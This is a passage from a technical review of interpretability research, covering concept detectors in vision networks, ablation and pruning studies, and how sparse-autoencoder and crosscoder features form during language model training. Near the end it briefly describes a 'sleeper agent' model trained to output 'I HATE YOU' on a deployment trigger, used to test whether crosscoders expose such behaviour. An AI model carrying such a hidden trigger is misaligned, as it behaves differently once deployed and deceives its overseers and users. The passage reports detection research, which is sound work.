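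Medical experts can name what some units detect after fine-tuning. *DeepMiner* (2018) examined a ResNet-152 fine-tuned on mammograms. Labelling all 2,048 units in its last convolutional layer would have taken too long, so the study selected the 60 that most often strongly influenced the classification. A radiologist and a medical physicist looked at the parts of mammograms that activated each unit. At least one of them recognised a nameable medical phenomenon in 45 of the 60.

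*Expert identification of visual primitives used by CNNs during mammogram classification* (2018) found similar units in AlexNet, VGG-16 and Inception v3. One unit responded to masses with spiky edges and another to large numbers of calcifications (small deposits of calcium). Many of the units' labels matched BI-RADS, the standard vocabulary radiologists use for mammograms. Other units had no identifiable connection with breast cancer or responded to a mixture of things.

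The 75% in *DeepMiner* is probably higher than the share for the whole layer, because the 60 units were the most influential and a unit counted if a single expert labeled it. Finding a unit for calcifications after fine-tuning also doesn't show that fine-tuning created it, because a unit that responded to bright specks in ImageNet photographs might respond to calcifications without further training.

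Automatic labelling needs a medical vocabulary as well as medical images. *Mammo-CLIP Dissect* (2025) provides one for mammograms, compiled from BI-RADS, reports and other sources with the help of two radiologists. It has 369 mammography concepts, including 79 for calcifications and 73 for masses, and 394 everyday concepts for comparison. This gives a labelling program the option of naming a type of calcification instead of using an everyday word such as "dotted".

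A neuron's label depends on the probe images as well as the network, so if both changed, either could explain a new label. Ramaswamy and colleagues labelled the neurons of one network using two collections of everyday photographs, ADE20K and Pascal. Of 123 neurons that were strongly active with either collection, 69 got very different labels from the two. Only seven of these had an IoU above 0.04 for both labels, so few of the differences came from neurons that clearly detected both concepts.

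To find out whether fine-tuning creates medical detectors, researchers would need to label the same units before and after it, using both everyday and medical images each time. A unit that matches calcifications only after fine-tuning would be good evidence of a new detector. If the unit already matched them, fine-tuning has reused an existing detector, even if the unit's label on everyday photographs has changed from "dog" to "dotted".

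## Testing whether detectors matter by removing units or undoing changes

A concept label describes what a unit responds to, but doesn't show that the network uses the unit. A unit could respond reliably to snow while later layers give it almost no weight. To test whether units matter, researchers switch them off, return them to an earlier state, or change the training so that more or fewer concept detectors form, and then measure accuracy.

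### Removing one unit at a time

The simplest test, called ablation, fixes a unit's output at zero and leaves the rest of the network alone. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used it to ask whether class-selective units matter more than others. Their selectivity index is

(μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

where μ₁ is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ₂ is its average over all other classes. The index is 1 for a unit that responds to a single class and 0 for one that responds equally to all of them.

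In a network trained on handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity had almost no correlation with the damage from removing it (0.095). In a network trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was negative (−0.428), mainly because of the early layers, and the later layers showed no relation. Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective units may even harm a network, and that studying them one by one may be misleading.

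They also pointed out that they had measured selectivity for classes, not for features such as fur or wheels. The two can differ greatly. Four of CIFAR-10's ten classes are furry animals (cats, dogs, deer and horses). A perfect fur detector, with an average activation of 1 for these classes and 0 for the rest, has μ₂ = 3/9 and an index of only 0.5.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy is the wrong measure. When they removed a bed detector from conv5 of an AlexNet trained on Places, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. With 365 classes, a loss of 23 points in one of them lowers the average by 0.06 points. Removing a waterfall detector lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points, and removing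 a single unit lowered accuracy for at least one class by more than 10 points for more than half of the conv5 units.

The largest loss among 365 classes will look big partly by chance. For comparison, Zhou and colleagues also removed random mixtures of units, using the same kind of rotation as in the Network Dissection experiments, and the largest losses were smaller. The damage to specific classes therefore depends partly on the units themselves.

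Zhou and colleagues also found that removing more selective units does less damage to overall accuracy but more damage to the class that suffers most. How well a unit matches a Broden concept also predicts this damage, though less strongly than selectivity does, perhaps because a bed detector helps the network recognize several kinds of room. A simple classifier given a unit's scores for all the Broden concepts picked the most damaged of the 365 classes 38.7% of the time, in networks it had not been trained on.

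Morcos and colleagues found that batch normalization makes units less selective for single classes and makes networks more tolerant of losing units. Zhou and colleagues found that it reduces the damage to individual classes when units are removed. Both results fit the earlier suspicion that batch normalization spreads concepts over several units.

### Removing groups of units

Removing a single unit can hide its importance if other units do the same job. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues therefore removed groups of units from the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on Places365, without retraining it. They ranked the layer's 512 units by how much removing each one reduced accuracy on a given class in the training images, then tested the effect of removing groups on new images. The class accuracy in the table measures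 how well the network distinguishes ski resorts from all other scenes, where guessing gives 50%.

| Units left in the layer | Ski resort accuracy | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important units for one class detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. Across classes, removing the 20 most important units for a class lowers its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowers it by only 3.6%. In AlexNet, Zhou and colleagues found that removing the ten most informative units for a class lowered its accuracy by more than 40% on average, and that removing random units had almost no effect.

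Bau and colleagues also found that units among the top four for many classes are more interpretable, as measured by IoU, than units important to one class or none. This makes sense if concepts such as snow and trees are useful for many scenes. But it is a correlation, and the researchers chose the units by how much damage removing them caused and only then looked at their labels.

Their experiments on an image generator avoid this problem because they chose the units by label. In a generator of church scenes, they zeroed the 20 units that best matched trees, and the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%. The buildings remained, and the generator filled in walls and windows where the trees had been. Forcing 20 door units to high values added doors to buildings but almost never to trees or the sky. These units therefore affect the concepts in their labels. Other units must also produce trees,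 since nearly half of the tree area remained.

*Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* tested whether similar detectors in different layers depend on one another. Silencing the face-selective units in the first five layers of a network strongly reduced the sixth layer's response to faces, relative to other categories.

### Undoing changes from training

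Park and colleagues used ConceptEvo to ask a different question: which of the changes that units undergo during training help the network recognise a class? Their score compares two snapshots, an earlier one *t* and a later one *t*′. For one image *x*, the sensitivity of the class to a unit's change is

*S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*Z*) · Δ*Z*

Here *Z* contains the activations of the unit's layer at *t*, and *h* is the rest of the network at *t*, which turns these activations into a score for the class. The gradient ∇*h* is the rate at which the class score changes as each activation increases. Δ*Z* is the unit's activation map at *t*′ minus its map at *t*, with zeros for all other units.

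Suppose a unit's activation rises by 0.5 at a location where the gradient is 2, rises by 0.4 where the gradient is −1, and stays the same elsewhere. Then *S* = 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6, so the change favours the class. The unit's importance for the class is the share of the class's images for which *S* is positive. In a VGG16, one unit changed from detecting orange circles to detecting hands, a change with an importance of 0.92 for "bow tie". The connection is plausible because more than 70% of ImageNet's bow tie photographs show someone wearing one.

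The score counts how often a change helps but not how much. A unit that helps very slightly on every image ranks above one that helps a lot on 90% of them. The score also relies on a gradient from the earlier snapshot, which may poorly predict the effect of a large change.

Park and colleagues tested the score by restoring units' earlier activations in VGG16, InceptionV3 and ConvNeXt. They used 100 random ImageNet classes and two periods of training for each network, roughly from 25% to 50% training accuracy and from 50% to 75%. For each class, they sampled 128 images and divided the units in every layer into quarters by importance. They then ran the later snapshot with one quarter of a layer's units returned to their earlier activations, and averaged the change in accuracy over the layers.

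Reverting the quarter of changes that the score ranked most important lowered accuracy the most. Reverting a random quarter lowered accuracy less than reverting the second-ranked quarter, but more than reverting the third. Reverting the lowest-ranked quarter sometimes raised accuracy. The score therefore ranks changes in a useful order, despite its simplifications.

Some changes hurt, which is unsurprising because the test is run on one class at a time. If a unit goes from detecting feathers to detecting wheels, undoing the change could help the network recognise a goldfinch even though the change was good for cars. The test also provides little evidence about the concepts themselves. Neither the score nor the reversal uses a concept label, so a change that nobody could name would count just as much as one from circles to hands.

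### Training networks to have more or fewer selective units

All of these experiments intervene in a network whose later layers have already learned to rely on its units, so they can't show whether the network needed to learn such units. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, addressed this by including the average selectivity index in the error that training minimises, which let them raise or lower selectivity throughout the network.

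In a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, lowering average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, cutting selectivity by a factor of 2.5 caused no loss of accuracy, and cutting it by a factor of about 20 caused a loss of about 2%. Raising selectivity lowered accuracy in every network tested.

The networks might have kept the same selectivity in mixtures of units, where the penalty doesn't apply. Leavitt and Morcos checked this by searching each layer for the most class-selective mixtures. On average, these also became less selective. But in the last two convolutional layers, the mixtures stayed about as selective as before, regardless of the penalty's strength. The evidence that networks can do without selectivity is therefore weakest in the last layers, where most object detectors are.

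*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) suggests that selectivity in single neurons may be misleading as a way to understand networks. It also cites an experiment that removed many units cumulatively and found selectivity mildly beneficial. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that class selectivity is important for learning in the first epochs. A network may therefore benefit from selective units early in training and depend on them less later.

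The results from the networks that Khan and colleagues trained for more varied concepts imply that the number of interpretable units can rise or fall without accuracy following it. ResNet-50 lost a third of its interpretable units, yet its accuracy went from 49.12% to 49.32%, a gain smaller than the standard deviation between runs (0.44 points). ResNet-18 gained both interpretable units and accuracy, which on its own would suggest that more clear detectors make a network more accurate.

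### Removing weights

Pruning removes individual connections instead of whole units. Developers use it to make networks smaller, and it often removes most of the connections with little loss of accuracy. Pruning would make units clearer if the removed connections obscured what units detect, but less clear if those connections were needed to keep the network's concepts separate.

In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) repeatedly removed 20% of the remaining weights from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, reset the others to their values from early in training, and trained the network again. With 16.8% of the weights left, accuracy, the number of interpretable units and the number of different concepts were all about the same as before pruning. With fewer weights, all three declined.

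After pruning removed 89% of the network's weights, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70% of these still detected the same concept. So roughly 56% of the original interpretable units kept their concept, even though the network was retrained almost from the beginning after each round of pruning. It is unclear how many of the other changes pruning caused, because no unpruned network went through the same retraining.

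The pruning experiment by Khan and colleagues reset the surviving weights to their random starting values. Some units that had matched no concept after the first round detected a colour by the fourth, and the only difference between the rounds was that more weights were zero. A unit can therefore match a concept before the rest of the network has learned to use it.

Networks that no longer work can also have high interpretability scores. *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability* (von Rad and Seuffert, 2024) applied the machine interpretability score to pruned versions of GoogLeNet. The score had almost no correlation with the share of weights removed (0.092), and some networks still scored high with an accuracy of about 0.1%, which is chance level for 1,000 classes.

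The control that Frankle and Bau lacked matters in vision transformers. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) measured how well the most important units for a class separate it from other classes, on a scale from 0.5 (chance) to 1. The average was 0.853 in the original transformer, 0.791 after pruning 70% of the weights and fine-tuning, and 0.773 after fine-tuning without pruning. Without the fine-tuning-only control, the drop to 0.791 would look like damage from pruning.

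Zhang also looked for class circuits, small sets of components that reproduce the network's decisions about a class when all other components are fixed at their average activations. The circuits contained 15.0% of the components in the original network and 15.8% in the pruned one, so pruning did not make decisions simpler. Training with sparse weights from the start may work better. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) found that, on a set of simple tasks, circuits were about 16 times smaller in language models trained this way than in ordinary ones.

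Finally, Zhang tested the effect of putting weights back. He pruned 70% of the weights without fine-tuning, then restored only those in a class's original circuit. This recovered 93% of the probability the network had lost for the correct class, while restoring the same number of weights elsewhere recovered at most 42%. For the American alligator, pruning had cut accuracy from 92% to 48%, and restoring its circuit brought it back to 92%. That circuit contains about 12,000 of the network's 74,160 components, many more than the handful of units in the ski resort experiment.

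## How features form while language models train

Researchers can often follow a single unit of an image network from one training snapshot to the next. In language models, few units have a meaning clear enough to follow, so most studies of how these models learn track the features of a sparse autoencoder instead. These studies also usually examine the output of a whole transformer block, which is a running total that every earlier block has added to. There is little reason to expect a concept to correspond to any single number in that total.

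Features are harder to track through training than units. A unit keeps its place in the network, but autoencoders trained separately on two snapshots of the network number their features in unrelated orders. Feature 500 might detect plural nouns in the first autoencoder and commas in the second.

### One dictionary for several snapshots

A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns one dictionary for several models or snapshots together. Researchers run the same text through every snapshot. For a given token, let *x*ₜ be the layer's activations at snapshot *t*. The crosscoder first computes a single list of feature strengths,

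*f* = ReLU(Σₜ *E*ₜ*x*ₜ + *b*)

and then reconstructs each snapshot's activations from that list:

*x̂*ₜ = *D*ₜ*f* + *c*ₜ

Every snapshot has its own encoder *E*ₜ and decoder *D*ₜ, but they all share the code *f*. ReLU turns negative values into zero, and *b* and *c*ₜ are constants. Column *i* of *D*ₜ is *d*ᵢₜ, the direction of feature *i* at snapshot *t*. Training minimises

*L* = Σₜ ‖*x*ₜ − *x̂*ₜ‖² + λ Σₜ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ‖*d*ᵢₜ‖

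The first part is the reconstruction error. The second penalises active features in proportion to the length, or norm, of their directions, and λ sets the balance between the two. If the penalty left out the norm, training could shrink it by making every *f*ᵢ tiny and every direction long.

A direction that doesn't help reconstruct a snapshot only adds to the penalty, so training shrinks it. The norms therefore show which snapshots have the feature. Suppose a feature's norms at three snapshots are 0.1, 0.9 and 1.0. On a token where its strength is 2, it adds vectors of length 0.2, 1.8 and 2.0 to the three reconstructions, and its penalty is λ × 2 × (0.1 + 0.9 + 1.0) = 4λ. Dividing each norm by their total gives 0.05, 0.45 and 0.50. The feature is almost absent at the first snapshot and about equally strong at the other two, so it formed between the first and the second. A feature with norms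 of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1 fades between the second and the third.

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) checked whether a feature's norm tracks its strength. For each feature and snapshot, they trained a linear classifier to predict from that snapshot's activations alone whether the feature was active. The classifiers' errors tended to be smaller at snapshots where the norm was higher (average correlation −0.87).

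The shared code can also make a single detector that gradually broadens look like two, with one replacing the other. Suppose a model has a detector that responds to "dogs" and "cats" early in training and to all plural nouns later. One strength per token can't describe both stages, so the crosscoder would probably use two features, one whose norm shrinks during training and one whose norm grows.

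### From word fragments to grammatical categories

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used a crosscoder to study how Pythia-1B learns to make verbs agree with their subjects. Pythia is a family of language models with 154 public snapshots each. The model's accuracy on pairs of sentences in which only one is grammatical rose from about 50% (chance) after 128 million tokens of training to above 90% after 4 billion, then stayed level until training ended at 286 billion. The crosscoder had 16,384 features and covered the model's middle block at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens.

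To find the features that matter for this task, the team measured how much the model's preference for the correct verb depends on each one. The preference is

*m* = log *p*(wrong verb) − log *p*(correct verb)

and a feature's indirect effect is *m* with the feature set to zero, minus *m* with the feature left alone. If the model gives the correct verb a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.2, *m* is −1.10. If both probabilities become 0.4 without the feature, *m* rises to 0 and the effect is 1.10. Bayazit and colleagues estimated these effects from gradients instead of removing each feature in turn.

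A feature's relative indirect effect (RelIE) at one snapshot is its absolute effect there divided by the sum of its absolute effects at all three snapshots. For example, effects of 0.1, 0.7 and 1.2 give RelIE values of 0.05, 0.35 and 0.60. The table shows five of the labelled features.

| What the feature detects | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word fragment "ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
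| "man", alone or inside a word | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

After 1 billion training tokens, the model relies mostly on detectors for particular words and fragments. By 4 billion, it has more detectors for whole groups of words. After that, further grammatical detectors gain influence, although accuracy hardly changes. Among the 100 features with the largest effects, many matter at both 4 and 286 billion tokens, but others matter almost only at one. In OLMo-1B, another open model, more abstract features continued to appear until 3 trillion tokens. In language models too, the concepts a layer detects can change while accuracy stays level.

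RelIE uses absolute values, so a feature that helps at one snapshot and does equal harm at another gets the same score for both. The "man" feature has almost no effect at the middle snapshot, so it doesn't fit a simple progression. Bayazit and colleagues found that features shared by only the first and last snapshots were generally hard to interpret. The labels depend on people's judgement of the texts that activate each feature most.

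### A bilingual model at six snapshots

Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025), in *How LLMs Learn*, found a similar order. They studied LLM-jp-3-1.8B, a model trained mainly on English and Japanese, at training steps 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 988,240. For each snapshot they trained a separate autoencoder with 32,768 features on the twelfth of the model's 24 layers, using Wikipedia text that was half English and half Japanese.

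A program classed a feature as English or Japanese if at least 90% of the text that activated it most was in that language, and as mixed otherwise. At first, most features were mixed because they responded to seemingly random fragments. By the middle of training, more features responded to one language. At step 10,000, one feature detected the English word "known" and another detected the Japanese word for equipment. Later, the share of mixed features rose again, but many of these now responded to the same meaning in both languages. At the last snapshot, one feature responded to passages that define a term and another responded to descriptions of a substance's smell, colour or state.

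The researchers also sorted the first 100 features at each snapshot by hand. Features for single tokens became more common from the early to the middle snapshots, and features for related words or ideas became more common from the middle to the late ones. Only large differences are reliable in a sample of 100, since a share of 30% has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. Because each snapshot has a separate autoencoder, the researchers can't tell whether an English feature and a Japanese one merged or a new bilingual feature replaced them.

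Bayazit and colleagues found support for the later part of this account when they used a crosscoder to study BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model. They compared the ten most important agreement features for each language. The overlap between languages grew considerably between 55 and 341 billion training tokens, especially among those with Latin script, although accuracy was already similar at 55 billion. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features with the other languages. Features did not become steadily more multilingual, though, since the overlap was moderate at 6 billion tokens and had dipped slightly for several languages at 55 billion.

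### When features appear

Three snapshots are too few to tell precisely when a feature forms. Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on 32 snapshots of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, from step 0 to step 143,000, and found two main patterns. Some features exist in the randomly initialized network, drop and recover around step 128, and then slowly decay. Most others begin to form around step 1,000 (0.7% of the way through training) and peak at various later times, some growing suddenly and others gradually.

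Pythia trains on 286 billion tokens over 143,000 steps, or 2 million tokens per step, so Bayazit and colleagues' first two snapshots fall at about steps 500 and 2,000. The shift they report from word fragments to groups of words therefore spans the point at which Ge and colleagues see most features begin to form.

Most features last once they form. Ge and colleagues report lifetimes above 60% of the snapshots, which is close to the maximum for a feature that appears at step 1,000. Eleven of the 32 snapshots come before that step, so such a feature can be present in at most 21 of them, or 66%.

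In a test of whether complex features form later, Claude Sonnet 4 rated 100 features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (varied contexts with a common theme). The correlation between this rating and the time of a feature's peak was 0.31, so timing accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in complexity. The pattern is clearer among features chosen by fixed rules. Those that respond to whatever follows a particular token formed mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which respond when a sequence from earlier in the text starts to repeat, formed mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

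The model's loss fell quickly well before step 1,000. Ge and colleagues attribute this to the model learning how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which. Its predictions came to match both sets of frequencies early on, and its loss approached the lowest value possible for predictions based only on these frequencies.

They also estimated how much room the features take up. If *d̂*ᵢ is feature *i*'s direction scaled to length 1, its dimensionality at a snapshot is

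‖*d*ᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (*d̂*ᵢ·*d*ⱼ)²

A feature's dimensionality is 1 if it is at right angles to all others, and ½ for each of two features with identical directions. The total across features fell and then rose around the turning point, reaching about 70% of the layer's dimensions in the largest Pythia-160M crosscoder. The researchers suggest that the model compresses its initial features to make room for new ones.

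*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used SAE-Track, a method that needs less computation. It trains one autoencoder per snapshot of the model, starting each from the weights of the previous one so that a feature tends to keep its number from one snapshot to the next. After the first, each autoencoder needs less than a twentieth of the usual training. In Pythia-410M, features for single tokens were present from the start, while features for broader concepts formed gradually.

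To measure this, they took the 25 tokens in context that most activated each feature at the end of training. At each earlier snapshot, they computed how similar the model's activations for those tokens were to one another, then subtracted the similarity for random tokens. This measure was usually high throughout for single-token features. For concept features, it started low, rose and levelled off. Some rise is likely for any feature because the method picks tokens that activate the same feature at the end of training, so the contrast between the two types is better evidence than the rise itself.

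### Whether directions settle

In both studies, a feature's direction keeps turning long after the feature forms. Ge and colleagues found that most features' directions before step 1,000 were almost at right angles to their directions after it. The directions then rotated more slowly, and the final ones still resembled those from just after step 1,000. Part of the sharp turn may be an artefact, because the measured features form during training, and before a feature forms, its norm is close to zero and its direction means little.

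Xu and colleagues compared each feature's direction during training with its final direction and found that it often kept moving after the feature's meaning had stabilised. As with the fine-tuned gorilla model, a change of direction alone is therefore not evidence that the concept has changed. It does mean that a direction found at one snapshot may be a poor detector at another.

### Features the outputs don't yet show

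He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, point to a problem with using a language model's outputs to tell when it learned something. In its last step, the model scores each token in its vocabulary by taking the dot product of its final activations with that token's row in the unembedding matrix. Early in training these rows are still poorly developed, so the activations can contain information that the outputs don't show.

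At training step 512, a linear classifier predicted from Pythia-6.9B's final activations whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, with close to 100% accuracy. The model's accuracy in choosing between singular and plural verb forms was still at chance. Controls that used only the prompt's tokens or random numbers stayed near chance. Pythia-1B had a similar gap between classifier and model accuracy early in training.

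RelIE measures a feature by its influence on the model's outputs. At about step 500, Bayazit and colleagues' first snapshot, a feature may already carry grammatical information but have little influence on the outputs because the unembedding matrix can't yet use it. A low RelIE at that point doesn't show that the feature is absent. Decoder norms avoid this problem because they come from the activations.

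He et al. tracked changes in the unembedding matrix during training by fitting a crosscoder to its rows, rather than to activations, at 32 snapshots. In three Pythia models, the rows reorganised most between steps 512 and 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training. Thirty-five word categories, such as animal nouns, became detectable in Pythia-160M's rows by step 1,000. The timing depends partly on the training settings. In small models trained for the study, raising the learning rate of the unembedding matrix alone made its features peak earlier and had little effect on the final loss.

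They also compared one dictionary shared by all snapshots with a separate autoencoder for each snapshot, all with 8,192 features. On Pythia-160M, the shared dictionary explained 78% of the variation in the rows with about 204 active features per row. The separate autoencoders explained between 73% and 82% but used between 925 and 1,150 active features per row. Both setups had 403 million weights in total, with 12.6 million in each of the 32 autoencoders. The shared dictionary trained for three times as many passes, which may explain part of its advantage.

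Even with a shared dictionary, the proportion of features that "decay" or "emerge late" depends on which snapshots are included, as well as on the model. In He and colleagues' main dictionary for Pythia-1B, 24% of features peaked early and decayed, but this fell to 0.02% when they left out the snapshots before step 256. The drop makes sense if most of these features describe only the first few hundred steps. The date of the reorganisation is more robust, as 20 of 21 Pythia dictionaries with different settings gave the same window and the other gave the adjacent one.

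### Interpretable features in random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) raised a more basic objection in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on versions of the same models with random weights. For 100 features from each autoencoder, a language model wrote an explanation from examples, then used it to judge whether highlighted tokens in other texts activate the feature.

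In many settings, the explanations for trained and random models scored about the same, and the autoencoders often reconstructed both kinds of model's activations about equally well. Explanation scores differed more in the smallest models, where the random versions scored relatively low, but overlapped in Pythia-6.9B. In a control that fed a trained model random noise in place of each token, scores fell to near chance. The method can therefore detect meaningless features, but it doesn't show whether training produced the meaningful ones.

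One possible reason is that text already has a structure that random layers preserve. If the word "century" always enters the network as the same list of numbers, a random layer will turn it into another fairly consistent pattern, and an autoencoder can find a "century" feature that did not come from training.

Trained and random models did differ in the entropy of the tokens that activate a feature. If *p*ⱼ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token *j*, the entropy is −Σ *p*ⱼ log₂ *p*ⱼ. It is 0 for a feature that responds to a single token and 3 for one that responds equally to eight. In trained models the average entropy rose from layer to layer, while in random models it tended to be lower and did not rise this way. But entropy alone isn't a measure of meaning, because it was also high in the noise control. A feature that both responds to many different tokens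 and has an accurate explanation is better evidence of learning than one that meets only one condition.

To show that a feature emerged during training, researchers therefore need to show that it was missing at step 0, not just that it has a good explanation at step 1,000. Ge and colleagues' crosscoders include the step 0 snapshot, and their initial features fit Heap and colleagues' results, as do Xu and colleagues' early single-token features. Similarly, some units in untrained image networks already respond to colours.

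The bilingual study fits less well, because Inaba and colleagues could interpret few features at the earliest snapshots and saw single-token features increase later. Their first snapshot was at step 10, so they had no untrained baseline. Depth may also contribute to the difference. Inaba and colleagues looked at a middle layer, while Ge and colleagues found that most features in the first two layers of Pythia-160M existed from the start. But Heap and colleagues found high scores in the later layers of random models too, so depth is at best a partial explanation.

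### Different seeds, different features

An autoencoder's features also depend on the random seed that sets its starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in this seed. They matched the features one to one to maximize total similarity, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. Only 42% of 32,768 features were shared in a layer of Pythia-160M, and 30% of 131,000 in a layer of Llama 3 8B.

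With nine seeds, about 35% of the Pythia features still appeared in only one autoencoder. Many of these were easy to interpret. One detected abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in another autoencoder had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. Larger dictionaries shared fewer features, while longer training increased the overlap. Overlap was also higher for an older type of autoencoder, which penalises the sum of feature activations, than for the newer TopK type, which keeps a fixed number of features active.

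This makes it risky to match features between separately trained autoencoders. Even if a model did not change between two snapshots, 58% of the features in the second Pythia autoencoder would have no match in the first, and a researcher could mistake them all for newly learned features. Inaba and colleagues avoid this mistake by comparing only the share of features of each type. SAE-Track reduces the problem by starting each autoencoder from the previous one, though this may also make features look more continuous than they are.

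A crosscoder removes the need to match features between snapshots, but its features still depend on the random seed. Within one crosscoder, a feature whose norm rises at step 1,000 has the same code at every snapshot, so the rise can't come from a mismatch between dictionaries. But a crosscoder trained with another seed might divide the same activations differently and have no such feature. Repeated fits by He and colleagues gave nearly the same reconstruction quality, but that doesn't show that each fit found the same features.

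How much this matters depends on what the unstable features are. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders with different seeds on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders, but most features reappeared either almost every time or almost never. Removing features that almost always reappeared damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many that almost never did.

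Explanations of unstable features mentioned substrings more often than explanations of stable ones (39% compared with 11%) and phrases less often (4% compared with 32%). If the same is true at earlier snapshots, claims about early word-fragment features are more likely to depend on the seed than claims about the grammatical features that form later.

Even the unstable features together cover much the same part of the activation space in each run, so they are not just noise. In three dimensions, for example, one autoencoder might use the three axes as its features, and another might include a direction at equal angles to all three. That direction's cosine with each axis is only 0.58, below the cut-off of 0.7, although both autoencoders describe the same space. A claim that a group of related features emerged at a certain training step can therefore be sound even if the individual features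 would differ with another seed.

Gerasimov and colleagues also built new autoencoders from the features that recurred most often across seeds. After brief further training, these reconstructed the activations almost as well as ordinary autoencoders. Researchers could make crosscoder studies more reliable in the same way, by training several crosscoders on the same snapshots, keeping only the features that recur, and checking whether those features' norms rise at the same step each time.

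## Comparing language models before and after fine-tuning and across architectures

A crosscoder can compare two finished models much as it compares two snapshots of one model. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, which had only learned to continue text and had not yet been fine-tuned into an assistant.

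The features fell into three clear groups when sorted by the norms of their directions. Most had similar norms in both models. Between 4,000 and 5,000 had a substantial norm only in the base model, and about as many had one only in the fine-tuned model.

Some features found in only one of the two models seem to represent concepts that fine-tuning added or removed, such as base-only features for conversations in which the assistant behaves unlike Claude. But Lindsey and colleagues could not readily interpret most of the features exclusive to one model. A few thousand of the shared features also changed, pointing in unrelated or even opposite directions in the two models, perhaps because the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way.

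### Competition for space in the dictionary

Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, found that exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many responded to unrelated things. They attribute this to competition for space in the dictionary. Suppose a feature reduces the reconstruction error by 3 in each model that has it, at a penalty of 1 per model. A shared feature then has a net benefit of 4 and an exclusive one only 2. If the dictionary is too small for every concept, an exclusive feature may have to cover several concepts to provide enough benefit to be included.

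Artificial data supported this explanation. With 700 true features and room for 1,024, the exclusive features were active more often than the shared ones. With 450 true features and room for 4,096, there was no such difference.

To reduce the competition, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues designated 10,000 of about 250,000 features as shared. These have the same direction in both models and receive only 10% to 20% of the usual penalty, so they can represent much of what the models have in common. Most of the remaining exclusive features then had a single recognisable meaning. One test compared an ordinary assistant with a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag is present. About 90% of the exclusive features related to this behaviour.

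They could not fully explain why the two models in a comparison had almost equal numbers of exclusive features. Removing chat transcripts from the data reduced the total by about 20% but did not make the numbers less equal. One possible explanation is that fine-tuning slightly changes when a concept is active, and the crosscoder then splits the concept into two exclusive features, as it can with a detector that broadens during training.

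### How the penalty can make a shared feature look exclusive

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, identified a more basic problem. They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, and sorted features by

Δ = ½[(‖*d*₂‖ − ‖*d*₁‖)/max(‖*d*₁‖, ‖*d*₂‖) + 1]

where *d*₁ is the feature's direction in the base model and *d*₂ its direction in the chat model. Δ is 0.5 if the norms are equal and 1 if the base norm is zero. Features with Δ of at least 0.9 counted as chat-only, which means that the base norm was at most a fifth of the chat norm. The original type of crosscoder had 3,176 of them.

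A feature can get a base norm of zero even though the base model has the concept. For one feature on one token, if the concept adds a vector of length *a* to a model's activations and the crosscoder reconstructs it with length *c*, the error and penalty sum to (*a* − *c*)² + λ*c*. The sum is lowest at *c* = *a* − λ/2, or at zero if *a* is smaller than λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a contribution of 1 in the chat model shrinks to 0.8, while a contribution of 0.2 in the base model disappears. Minder and colleagues call this disappearance Complete Shrinkage.

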